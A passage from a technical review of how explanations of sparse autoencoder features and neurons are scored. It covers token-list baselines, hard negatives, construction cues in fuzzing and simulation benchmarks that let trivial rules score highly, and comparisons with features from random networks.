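A list of tokens therefore becomes less sufficient in later layers, but the graph gets worse too, so the ratio between their scores hardly changes. Foote and colleagues found one neuron that responds to almost any token in a repeating sequence. A table for that neuron would list many unrelated words and miss the pattern.

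They also tried a table that requires the five preceding tokens to match. Its precision was between 0.86 and 0.97, but its recall was at most 0.26 because exact sequences seldom recur. More context helps only if the description also specifies which parts matter.

The plain table would score better on a correlation metric than its precision suggests. Approximating the correlation as √(P × R) gives about 0.63 in layer 0 and 0.40 in layer 5. These figures are rough because the inputs are averages over many neurons, and they aren't comparable to OpenAI's simulation scores, which come from a different model and different text.

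Two choices in the experiment put the table at a disadvantage. One is that the table stores each token's highest activation, while OpenAI's stores the average, so a word the feature fired on once can get the same value as a word it always fires on. Suppose the "May" feature also fires at 10 on every "January", and a 20-token text contains two uses of "January", four of "May" as before, and 14 other words. A table of averages gets r = 0.83 on this text, and a table of maxima gets 0.76.

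The length of the texts also matters. In 1,024 tokens, a word can recur many times in contexts where the neuron does not activate, and each of those occurrences can lower the table's precision. This can happen far less often in the 32-token passages that Paulo and colleagues use. Even for the same neurons, the same table would probably score closer to a contextual description on short passages.

### Lists read from the weights

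Direct comparisons of this kind are scarce for SAE features. *DECODE* (2026), a pipeline for diagnosing failed explanations, scores explanations on how well they separate activating passages from randomly sampled non-activating ones. Its baseline is the chance score of 0.5. Chen's rules don't provide a direct comparison either, because they ignore the words.

Some pipelines take token lists from the model's weights instead of from text. They multiply a feature's output direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest numbers are the ones the feature makes more likely. One of the explainers on Neuronpedia has received this list along with the activating passages since May 2025. A fair token baseline for that explainer would need the same list, since some of the apparent insight in its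 explanations may come from the list.

A list like this describes what a feature does to the output, which may have little to do with the words that activate it. Neuronpedia has a GPT-2 small feature whose explanation is "lo". The tokens it makes less likely include "mM", "tox" and "Mercury", and nobody could guess "lo" from those.

Human labels reflect the same split. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed labels that experts had written for 722 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Four of the 15 most common labels are about promoting or predicting verbs, such as "promotes singular verbs", and they cover 66 features (9%). A feature that promotes "is" and "has" presumably fires on a word before the verb, so a list containing "is" and "has" might describe its effect perfectly and still get a simulation score near zero. Intervention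 scoring would be a fairer test of such a list because it measures the feature's effect on the output.

*Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* gets descriptions from the weights in another way. The method scales a vector in the feature's direction to the typical length of a token vector in Gemma-2B and substitutes it for a little-used token. It then prompts the model to define this "ghost token" and follows the five most likely continuations at each step, producing a tree of possible definitions. This treats the feature as a word, so it should work well for features that stand for words and less well for a feature like the "May" one, because the method never shows the feature in a sentence.

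### Non-activating passages that contain the word

The "May" example suggests testing explanations on hard negatives, which are non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for sentences like these because they are better at falsifying wrong explanations. They report that testing this way exposes biases in existing explanation methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad.

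McCann describes the problem they address as a recall bias, meaning that an explanation loses little by being too broad when the passages are random. The formula above gives the "May" rule a balanced accuracy close to 1.0 with random passages, 0.75 if half of the non-activating passages contain the verb, and 0.5 if they all do.

Ma and colleagues also change the explanations themselves. They report that explanation quality improves with a structured format, made up of separate components, and with a tree-based procedure that refines an explanation over several rounds. In 2023, OpenAI had already raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them.

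However, the kind of similarity used to choose test sentences affects which explanations score worse. Suppose a feature activates on "May" only when it names the month. "The meeting is on 4 June" is close in meaning to "The meeting is on 4 May" but doesn't activate the feature. The explanation "dates and months" wrongly predicts activation there, while a token list containing only "May" correctly predicts none. A test built only from sentences with similar meanings could therefore make token lists look better compared with ordinary explanations. Showing where a token list fails requires passages that contain the listed word but don't activate the feature, such as "May I come in?". A good test would include both kinds of passage and report their results separately.

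Researchers can also insert the word into unusual contexts instead of searching for them. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) insert tokens into text to test features that supposedly respond to reasoning. They suspect that some of these features respond to cues that regularly accompany reasoning. They argue on theoretical grounds that an SAE trained for sparsity can keep a stable, simple cue and suppress the much more varied activity that makes up the reasoning itself. If inserting a phrase such as "let me think" into a recipe activated such a feature, a token list would describe it better than "reasoning".

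Some metrics barely respond to hard negatives, even when the text includes them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether a metric's score falls when extra, incorrect labels are added to a neuron's concept, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. For neurons in the final layer of an image model, correlation passed the test in 99.9% of cases, while balanced accuracy passed in only 23% and the area under the ROC curve in 29%.

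The "May" feature shows why. Suppose the two months and two verbs are spread over a test of 20,000 tokens instead of 20. The rule "fires on May" now makes two mistakes among 19,998 non-activating tokens, so its balanced accuracy is 0.99995, but its correlation is 0.71. Balanced accuracy divides the false alarms by the number of non-activating items, which is very large for a rare feature. Correlation falls when there are many false alarms relative to real firings. Detection and fuzzing therefore need a far higher proportion of hard negatives than natural text contains. The natural proportion could be enough for simulation if the test text is long enough to include some.

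### Features that really are words

A token list can still be a good explanation. If a feature fires on every "Chris" and on nothing else, "the word Chris" is the correct explanation, and the baseline scores well because it is right. The score is not inflated, because an explanation that only names a word gets no credit for anything more.

Neuronpedia has a feature of this sort, number 13023 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo explained it as instances of the word "Chris" with "varying levels of specificity", and GPT-4o mini as "mentions of a specific individual named 'Chris'". The SAE reads the model's activations before the first layer has combined information from different tokens, so the activations at each position depend only on the token there and its place in the text. The feature can't depend on which Chris the text is about, so the second explanation is false, and the word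 "Chris" alone is a better explanation than either.

One explanation of the "lo" feature, from the same SAE, is "repeated occurrences of the term 'lo' in various contexts", but nothing at this point in the network could detect a repetition. On random non-activating passages, these explanations and the bare words would score about the same, because the scorer only has to look for "Chris" or "lo". The token list shows that the extra claims have no support.

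The same reasoning applies to all 24,576 features of that SAE. A table of tokens and positions would describe each of them completely, although the table might be long. In later layers, attention has mixed in information from other tokens, so a feature can depend on context. One way to test whether it does is to search for hard negatives, which are passages that contain the listed word but don't activate the feature. If there are none, the feature is probably lexical. Another measure is token entropy, which captures how widely a feature's firings are spread over the vocabulary. It is also useful for comparing trained networks with random ones.

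Individual examples can't show how common single-word features are in later layers. McCann's collection has ten features labelled "she" and nine labelled "he", which suggests they may be common, but the labelled features are not a random sample. All ten "she" features come from the same layer and component of a model, and so do the nine "he" features. If "she" were a complete description, the ten features would fire in the same places, and it would be odd for an SAE to have ten dictionary entries for them.

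McCann proposes, but does not run, a test that could settle such cases. For a feature and a similar neighbour, the scorer sees one text on which only the feature fires and another on which only the neighbour fires, and is correct if it rates the first text higher. The discrimination score is the share of correct ratings, averaged over several neighbours. If the explanation fits both features equally well, the expected score is about 0.5. McCann estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score.

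McCann's alternative, which takes less work, is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would be a mistake for lexical features. A perfect score for "she" would drop to 0.1 even if the label were accurate, and a label would lose points whenever a matching feature in another layer fit the same description. The pairwise test is more informative, partly because a lack of texts to run it on is itself a result. If there are hardly any texts on which one "she" feature fires and another doesn't, the two are near duplicates and the shared label is correct for both. If there are plenty, the features differ in something besides the word, which the list doesn't capture.

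## Can a rule that ignores both the explanation and the text score well?

A rule that ignores both the explanation and the text can score well on several public test sets. Unlike a token list, which depends on the words in a passage, the explanation-free rules that Chen tested use only how the items were built. On the fuzzing items that Neuronpedia stores, one such rule has a higher average score than the language models that read both the explanation and the passage.

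Other tests of language models have had similar problems. In natural language inference, for example, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers found that a model could often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. Chen's rules use even less information, and they are simple enough that short formulas describe the scores they can get.

Chen examined four public pipelines and found that three contain a cue, a detail of how the items are built that helps reveal the answer. These results come from a single-author preprint whose code Chen plans to release on publication, so they still need independent replication. That should be feasible because much of the underlying data is already public.

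### The peak in the middle of the passage

Neuronpedia stores many fuzzing runs for one SAE, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Chen randomly sampled 500 of the SAE's features, which had 1,001 runs between them: 500 by Gemini 2.0 Flash, 500 by Llama 3.1 70B and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly all the passages are 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia cuts the activating ones around the feature's strongest activation. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the strongest activation is on the ninth token, in the centre.

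In fuzzing, the correct marks go on the tokens where the feature is most active, so an activating passage almost always has a mark at its centre. In non-activating passages, a sampling routine places the marks and almost never picks the centre. The rule "yes if the centre token has a mark" therefore reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the stored scorers on the same items (0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama). The rule beats Llama on 437 runs and loses on 23.

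The cropping also lets a rule that ignores both the explanation and the text score well in simulation. Predicting 1 on the centre token and 0 everywhere else, for every feature, gives a mean simulation score of 0.732. Chen also ran two scorers on the stored passages of the 49 features used earlier to compare right and shuffled explanations. Those features come from the first 50 in Neuronpedia's order, not from the random sample. With the right explanations, Jev scores 0.478 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.386. Both demonstrably use the explanations, but they score lower than the centre rule, which gets about 0.72.

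The rule's score depends on a few averages, none of which involves the explanation. Let c be the rule's prediction (1 on centre tokens, 0 elsewhere), and let π now stand for the share of all tokens that are centre tokens. The mean true activation is μ_c on centre tokens and μ_o on other tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the true activations over all tokens. The correlation then follows in three steps:

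1. The mean of c is π, and its variance is π(1 − π).
2. The mean of activation × c is πμ_c, because c is zero away from the centre. The mean activation over all tokens is πμ_c + (1 − π)μ_o. The covariance is therefore πμ_c − π[πμ_c + (1 − π)μ_o], which simplifies to π(1 − π)(μ_c − μ_o).
3. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

r = (μ_c − μ_o) × √[π(1 − π)] / σ

Suppose the test has four sequences of five tokens each. The feature's activations are 10, 6, 0 and 0 on the four centre tokens and 0 on all other tokens. Then π = 4/20 = 0.2, μ_c = 4 and μ_o = 0. The mean activation is 0.8 and the mean squared activation is 136/20 = 6.8, so σ = √(6.8 − 0.64) = 2.48. The centre rule scores 4 × 0.4 / 2.48 = 0.64, even though it predicts activity in two sequences that have none.

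When the feature is silent away from the centre, as it is here, the formula reduces to

r = √[ (1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²) ]

where κ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. The rule scores best when the centre activations are all similar. Neuronpedia's stored sets have 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages per feature, so a feature that always fired at the same strength, and only on the centre token, would have κ² = 0.25. The rule would score 0.89. Real features fall short of this because their peaks differ in strength and neighbouring tokens are often active too. On the first 50 features in Neuronpedia's order, the centre token accounts for 68% of the total activation on average.

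This cue is easy to avoid. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token windows in which the peak can be anywhere. In those runs, always predicting the centre scores 0.003 in simulation, and the centre rule for fuzzing scores 0.552. However, the number of marks still reveals most of the answers.

### The number and position of the marks

The stored runs include each passage, its activations and the scorer's verdict, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code, a fork of an older EleutherAI library. For an activating passage, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's maximum. For a non-activating passage, it resets its random seed to 22 and draws a fixed number of positions, so the marks land in the same places each time.

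Chen had to infer which version of the fork produced the stored runs, and a different seed would have put the marks on non-activating passages somewhere else. To see how much this matters, Chen calculated the centre rule's expected score if those marks fell at random. A non-activating passage has 3.6 marks on average, so in a 17-token window the centre would be marked, and the rule would be wrong, about 21% of the time. The rule's balanced accuracy would fall to 0.880, still above the scorers' average of 0.838. But it would score higher than the scorer on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

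A rule that only counts the marks avoids this uncertainty, since the count doesn't depend on the seed. It answers "yes" unless the item has exactly the number of marks that the code gives to non-activating passages, and it scores 0.969.

The counts differ because the code uses two definitions of an active token. In activating passages, it marks only tokens above the 0.3 threshold. To set the number of marks in a non-activating passage, it counts the tokens with any activation in each activating passage, averages those counts and rounds up. The GPT-2 runs average 3.6 marks on non-activating passages and 1.9 on activating ones. The Gemma runs average 19.9 and 9.2, and the counting rule scores 0.981 on them, though Chen found only 27 such runs, covering 12 features.

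Neuronpedia's description of the *eleuther_fuzz* score says that non-activating contexts have random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as activating ones. That would be roughly true if it meant all active tokens, but a scorer sees only the highlighted ones.

The newest version of EleutherAI's library, delphi, uses 32-token windows that by default aren't centred on the peak. (A setting meant to centre them currently does the opposite.) Only 2.8% of peaks fall on position 24, counting from zero, so always predicting that position scores about zero in simulation. For fuzzing, however, delphi marks position 24 and at least one other position in every non-activating passage. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark at position 24, so the rule "yes if position 24 has no mark" scores ½ × (0.957 + 1), or about 0.978.

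Centring the windows in delphi doesn't fix this. The activating passages then also have marks on position 24, so a mark there no longer distinguishes the two groups, but one of the extra marks on the non-activating passages still does.

| Fuzzing items | Rule for answering "yes" | Rule's balanced accuracy | Stored scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Centre token has a mark | 0.979 (0.880 with random positions) | 0.838 |
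| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks differs from the non-activating number | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks differs | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default windows | No mark on position 24 | 0.978 | None |
| delphi, default windows | Number of marks differs | 0.944 | None |
| delphi, centred windows | No mark on position 24 | 0.491 | None |
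| delphi, centred windows | No mark on position 31 (chosen after seeing the data) | 0.994 | None |
| delphi, centred windows | Number of marks differs | 0.935 | None |

Chen built the delphi items locally for 50 features and didn't run a language model on them, so there is no scorer to compare with. Chen also noticed that delphi resets to the same random seed before drawing passages for the explainer and for the test, so the explainer has already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test examples. The explanation may fit those examples unusually well, which could raise scores in a way that none of these rules would detect.

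SAEBench is the pipeline where a rule that ignores both the explanation and the text has no usable cue. Its windows are also centred on the peak, but it uses detection, which shows the passages without marks.

### How much can marks give away?

There is a limit on what any rule based only on marks can score. Suppose a rule says "yes" to a share q₊ of the activating items and a share q₋ of the non-activating ones. Its balanced accuracy is

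½ × (q₊ + 1 − q₋) = ½ × (1 + q₊ − q₋)

The rule has to give the same answer to all items with the same pattern of marks. If a pattern makes up a share p₊ of the activating items and p₋ of the non-activating ones, saying "yes" to it adds p₊ to q₊ and p₋ to q₋. The best rule therefore says "yes" to exactly those patterns for which p₊ is larger than p₋. Adding up p₊ − p₋ over those patterns gives a quantity called the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if the two sets of items have identical distributions of marks and 1 if they have no pattern in common. So

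balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

The same bound applies to rules that use only part of the pattern, such as the number of marks. Suppose four activating passages have 1, 1, 2 and 4 marks, and every non-activating passage has 2. Both groups average 2 marks, but TV is 0.75, so the best counting rule scores 0.875. It labels passages with 1 or 4 marks "yes" and those with 2 marks "no". To remove this cue, a test has to give both groups the same distribution of mark counts.

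This probably also affected the original fuzzing design, because EleutherAI gave every incorrectly marked passage the average number of marks. If the number of marks in correctly marked passages varied much around that average, a rule that counts marks could have told the two kinds of passage apart. EleutherAI's language-model scorers evidently didn't tell them apart, because the group reported that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples".

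Chen also checked whether newer scorers were using the centre cue. In the first 50 features, three scorers each judged 16 items on which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. Eleven were activating passages with no mark at the centre, and the scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were non-activating passages with a mark at the centre, which all three scorers rejected. The scorers therefore mostly went against the centre rule, although 16 items are too few to rule out a weaker influence.

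It is less clear whether scorers use the number of marks. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing prompt shows five items at a time, so a model could compare the number of marks in each. Chen found that the scorers were somewhat more accurate on features where the counting rule was also more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The scorers might be using the count, or the scorers and the rule might both just do well on features that fire sharply on a few tokens.

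There is separate evidence that fuzzing scores are fragile. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reworded the explanations of SAE features and measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. For detection, the share was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other, but for fuzzing it was only 0.24 and 0.27. A cue that gave every feature a similar fuzzing score would lower this share, because scores would differ little between features. A scorer that was overly sensitive to wording would also lower it, which is how van der Ben and colleagues interpret the result. Because either could produce low shares, the experiment supports caution about fuzzing but can't confirm Chen's explanation.

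### Knowing which sequences are active

A rule can inflate its simulation score without any information about individual tokens. On OpenAI's top-and-random sets, it can score fairly well by predicting higher values for the top sequences than for the random ones, even if it predicts the same value for every token within a sequence.

The ceiling for such rules comes from splitting each true activation into two parts: the mean of its sequence and the difference from that mean. Within any sequence, the differences add up to zero. If the prediction is constant across the sequence, multiplying it by the differences and adding them up also gives zero, so they contribute nothing to the covariance. Only the sequence means matter, and the correlation becomes

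r = r_b × η, where η = √(variance of the sequence means / total variance)

Here r_b is the correlation between the predictions and the true sequence means, with longer sequences weighted more heavily. Since r_b can't exceed 1, no rule of this kind can score above η, which is the score for predicting each sequence's true mean. The ceiling for token lists has the same form, with words in place of sequences.

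In the example with centre activations of 10, 6, 0 and 0, the sequence means are 2, 1.2, 0 and 0. Their variance is 0.72 and the total variance is 6.16, so η = √(0.72/6.16) = 0.34. A rule that predicts 1 throughout the two active sequences and 0 throughout the others has r_b = 0.94 and scores 0.32. Predicting each sequence's mean activation instead would score only 0.02 higher.

Chen checked 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL and found that OpenAI's public files always list the five most activating sequences first. A rule that predicts 1 on every token of those five sequences and 0 on the rest gets an average simulation score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. It scores higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. The rule reaches nearly four fifths of the average ceiling η of 0.288 using only the order of the sequences.

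Chen came up with this rule after seeing the data, so its margin over GPT-4 may be too high. GPT-4 also never saw the order of the sequences, so it can't have used it. The comparison still makes GPT-4's score hard to interpret, because it shows that scoring 0.160 doesn't require any ability to find the right tokens.

GPT-4 could have identified the top sequences in other ways. If the explanation is about legal contracts, predicting higher values throughout a passage from a contract makes sense, and the explanation deserves credit for that. But top-activating passages might also stand out for reasons unrelated to the explanation, such as code or a lot of repetition.

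The proportion of top sequences also affects the highest score the rule can reach. According to its documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, OpenAI's release includes samples from several activation ranges and a completely random sample for each neuron. Researchers could use these to test the rule on a different mixture.

### Separating the two sources of a simulation score

Splitting the predictions in the same way as the activations divides any simulation score into a part from within sequences and a part from between them:

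r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here η̂ is the same ratio as η, computed on the predictions, so it measures how much of their variation is between sequences. r_w is the correlation between the true and predicted differences from the sequence means. The first term is the credit for picking the right tokens within a sequence, and the second is the credit for ranking the sequences correctly. There are no cross terms because the differences add up to zero in every sequence.

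In the example, the centre rule makes the same prediction for every sequence, so η̂ = 0 and its whole score of 0.64 comes from within sequences. The sequence-mean rule has η̂ = 1, and its whole score of 0.34 comes from between sequences. A rule that used both cues, predicting 1 only on the centre tokens of the two active sequences, would score 0.97 (0.86 from within sequences and 0.11 from between them), still without needing the explanation or the text.

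The split also reveals scorers that pick the right sequences but the wrong tokens. Suppose a scorer predicts 1 on the second token of each active sequence and 0 everywhere else. Its score is −0.11, because the feature fires on the third token. Adding 1 to every prediction in those two sequences raises the score to 0.19, although the scorer still picks the wrong token.

Chen used this split to examine Jev's lead over GPT-4 on OpenAI's 400 neurons, where Jev scores 0.197 and GPT-4 scores 0.160. Jev is ahead on 256 of the neurons. Chen had planned this comparison in advance but added the split afterwards. The within-sequence part accounts for 0.010 of the 0.037 gap, and the between-sequence part accounts for 0.027. About three quarters of Jev's lead therefore comes from better predictions of which sequences are active.

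Jev has a small advantage at finding tokens. Its within-sequence correlation r_w is 0.165, compared with 0.143 for GPT-4, and it is higher on 242 of the 400 neurons. The lead disappears when Chen uses rank correlation over all tokens, which ignores the size of the activations. Jev then scores 0.074 and GPT-4 0.083, a difference that could be chance. When Jev's ratings use a coarser four-level scale, GPT-4 is ahead on this measure.

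Jev was also given each whole sequence, while GPT-4 could use only the text before each token. This difference doesn't seem to explain Jev's lead, since hiding the later text from Jev on 100 neurons lowered its score only from 0.185 to 0.182. It is harder to rule out that Jev was trained on the benchmark, because OpenAI's data has been public since 2023 and Jev's developer hasn't disclosed the training data.

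Both scorers score below 0.288, which is what predicting each sequence's true mean for all its tokens would score. Their results on this benchmark therefore show little about how well they find tokens within a sequence unless the within-sequence part of the score is reported too.

### Building test items without the cues

Chen first tried to remove the position cue by joining four stored snippets into one longer passage and recomputing the activations. This only moved the cue, because the activations now peaked at the centres of the four pieces. A rule that predicted activity at those centres scored 0.496, while Jev scored 0.476 on the same passages with the right explanations.

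Cutting new windows from ordinary web text worked better. These are the 64-token windows used to compare right and shuffled explanations. When cutting a window around a place where the feature fires, Chen drew the position of the peak uniformly at random. Always predicting the centre scores 0.003 on these windows, and the best fixed position for all features, which Chen chose after seeing the results, scores only 0.015.

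The method of drawing the position can skew where the peaks fall. In an earlier version, Chen picked an occurrence of the feature and then drew a position from those that the surrounding text allowed. The peaks piled up at both ends of the windows, probably because a token near the start of a text can only appear early in a window and a token near the end can only appear late. Chen discarded that set before scoring anything.

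Some position information remains for individual features. A rule that uses the true activations to choose the best position for each feature scores 0.171. With so few peaks per feature, one position will often match a strong activation by luck. Jev scores 0.331 on these windows and beats this rule on 38 of the 49 features. Llama-3.1-8B averages 0.194 but beats the rule on only 25, so its advantage could be due to chance.

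The new windows still contain a sequence cue, because half of them come from places where the feature fires. Predicting the true mean of each window would score 0.166. Chen therefore keeps the mixture and reports the within-sequence part separately. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 comes from within windows and 0.045 from between them. This is much better evidence that Jev finds the right tokens than its lead on OpenAI's benchmark is.

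Recomputing activations on new text can itself introduce a cue. Many language models are designed to receive a special token (BOS) at the start of a sequence, and transformers tend to produce unusually large internal activations at the first position, whichever token is there. When Chen left out the BOS token, the first real word took the first position. That word's activation vector was 29.4 times as long as the median for other tokens, and the word typically accounted for 84% of the SAE's total activation. Many features would then have seemed to peak on the first word of every window, and a fixed-position rule could easily exploit that pattern.

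Comparing the recomputed activations with Neuronpedia's stored ones revealed the mistake. The median correlation across features was 0.082 without the BOS token and 0.978 with it.

The total variation bound suggests removing the mark cues from fuzzing by drawing the marks for non-activating passages from the same distribution as the marks for activating ones. For instance, each non-activating passage could copy its mark positions from a randomly chosen activating passage for the same feature. The total variation distance is then zero, so any rule that uses only the marks has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages of the same length, each set of marks can be used once in each class, which makes the score exactly 0.5. Chen derived this method but did not build or score any items with it.

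Copied marks would not suit every fuzzing design. In EleutherAI's original version, the incorrectly marked passages also activate the feature. If the windows were centred on the peak, marks copied from another activating passage would usually land on the right token, so the "incorrect" item would be correctly marked. The windows would first need random offsets, and the code would have to reject any copied marks that landed on an active token. This rejection would change the distribution again, so the bound would no longer guarantee a score of 0.5.

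A scorer can still guess from the text when the marks are matched. On activating passages, the marks fall on tokens with something in common, such as verbs of movement. The copied marks fall on whatever tokens are in those positions, which might be a comma or half of a name. A language model could learn to reject marks that look arbitrary without knowing what the feature responds to. Measuring this would require running the scorer on the same items without an explanation.

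## Do scores fall when the features or the network are random?

Scores fell clearly in the first experiments with random features or networks, in 2023. They fell much less, or not at all, in recent experiments that used larger networks or paired random directions with a trained encoder. In all these experiments, only the feature or the network it comes from is random. The explainer and scorer work as usual, so an explanation can still be accurate and its high score justified.

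### The first comparisons

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small research model. They worked mainly on its residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. They compared the SAE features with four alternatives: the individual positions in that list, random directions, the directions with the most variance (found by principal component analysis), and directions chosen by independent component analysis to make their activations as independent of each other as possible.

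Each method supplied 150 features. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each feature from five 64-token fragments with very high activations. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones, so each simulation score is computed from 640 tokens.

The SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE features were barely ahead. The scores were modest. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31.

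Cunningham and colleagues first scored the features on a mix of top-activating and random fragments, which could have made the test too easy because strong activations are easy to tell from weak ones. When they scored the features again on random fragments only, the scores dropped considerably, but the SAE features still led, especially in the early layers. The mix of fragments therefore doesn't explain the SAE features' lead.

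Sparsity might explain part of it. A random direction usually responds a little to many unrelated things. Suppose its activation is the sum of 25 independent contributions with equal variance. An explanation that perfectly describes one of them has a correlation of √(1/25) = 0.2 with the total. A sparse feature with one dominant contribution can score much higher, whether or not it matters to the network. The same experiments provide some evidence for this. Scores correlated weakly (0.20) with the skew of a feature's activations, which is high when a few strong activations stand out from the rest. Independent component analysis, the best of the alternatives, also favours directions with unusual activation patterns.

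An SAE feature also has a threshold, so it can stay at zero when activity along its direction is weak. Cunningham and colleagues considered whether this gave the SAEs an unfair advantage and concluded that it did not explain their better scores.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic randomized the network instead of the directions, comparing features from trained and random one-layer transformers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that interpretability scores effectively separated the two in that comparison.

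### Larger random networks

Heap and colleagues found a different result in larger networks. They trained SAEs on five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each model.

Two of the versions have entirely random weights. "Step-0" is the model before training. The "re-randomised" version replaces each trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, which keeps the weights at a realistic scale. Another version re-randomises everything except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input and output.

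The control instead keeps the trained weights but feeds the network noise. It draws a new random vector each time a token occurs, so the word "small" is a different vector every time. An SAE trained on this network has no consistent pattern to find, so its features should score at chance.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B both to explain the features and to score the explanations. They report fuzzing scores as the area under the ROC curve. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlap across the layers, while the control's scores stay near chance.

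The appendix gives individual scores for two randomly sampled features from each of eight layers of this model. The table averages these scores over groups of four layers and includes token entropy, which is low when a feature fires on only one or a few tokens.

| Network | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
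| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomised, all weights | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Over all eight layers, the trained network averages 0.85, the random networks 0.84 to 0.87, and the control 0.49. In the later layers, the random networks score higher than the trained one. Each cell covers only eight features, which gives most of the fuzzing averages a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference in the later layers is suggestive at best.

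The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models and narrowed as the models grew. If model size is the cause, this would reconcile the result with Bricken and colleagues' one-layer experiment. But the cause may instead be SAE size. Heap and colleagues made each SAE 64 times as wide as its input activations, so larger models also had larger SAEs. They suggest that features become more specific in a larger SAE and therefore easier to classify. When they varied the SAE's width on the 160-million-parameter model from 16 to 128 times the width of the activations, the networks kept the same order. That makes the result more robust, but separating the effects of model size and SAE size would require SAEs of equal size on small and large models.

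Other checks gave similar results. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference on the two models tested. On the billion-parameter model, an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active features per token reconstructed the activations much worse, but its interpretability scores were similar to those of the standard SAEs. With only a million training tokens, however, scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and declined sharply with depth.

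### Why random networks have features that are easy to explain

The likely reason is that random weights don't erase which token the network is reading. Heap and colleagues show with a short argument that sparse structure in the input can survive multiplication by a random matrix. Suppose an activation vector x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D. Let z list how strongly each direction is present, and let ε be some noise:

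x = Dz + ε

Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The new vector has the same sparse list z, but its dictionary is now WD. An SAE can look for the columns of WD just as it would for those of D. If one entry of z represented the word "vegetables" before the multiplication, it still does afterwards.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with two layers. The outputs still looked like sparse combinations. Even Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, produced outputs that looked fairly sparse. A random network might therefore preserve structure in its input, create the appearance of it, or both. Heap and colleagues don't determine which effect matters more in transformers.

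The control fits the first account. It has the trained weights but lacks consistent token vectors, and it scores at chance. The random networks have consistent token vectors and score as well as the trained network, even though their weights are untrained. High scores therefore seem to require consistent token vectors but not learned weights. We can't conclude that the learned weights add nothing, because the control gives a trained network input unlike anything it was trained on.

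The result may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so a sparse feature for it will look sensible. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare. The sparse patterns that an SAE finds in a random chess model may therefore mean nothing to a chess player.

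### Features that stay tied to single tokens

Token entropy shows a difference that the average fuzzing score misses. To compute it, Heap and colleagues take the strongly activating passages used to write the explanation and add up the feature's activation on each distinct token. If pₜ is the share of the total that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that fires only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread equally over M different tokens has an entropy of log M. The published values apparently use a normalised scale, since the highest is only 0.74.

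In the trained network, the average entropy of the sampled features rises from 0.14 in the earlier layers to 0.52 in the later ones. In the random networks, entropy stays low throughout. Their later layers have features for "vegetables", for "record" and for the ampersand, all with fuzzing scores of at least 0.96. A token list is already a good explanation for single-token features like these.

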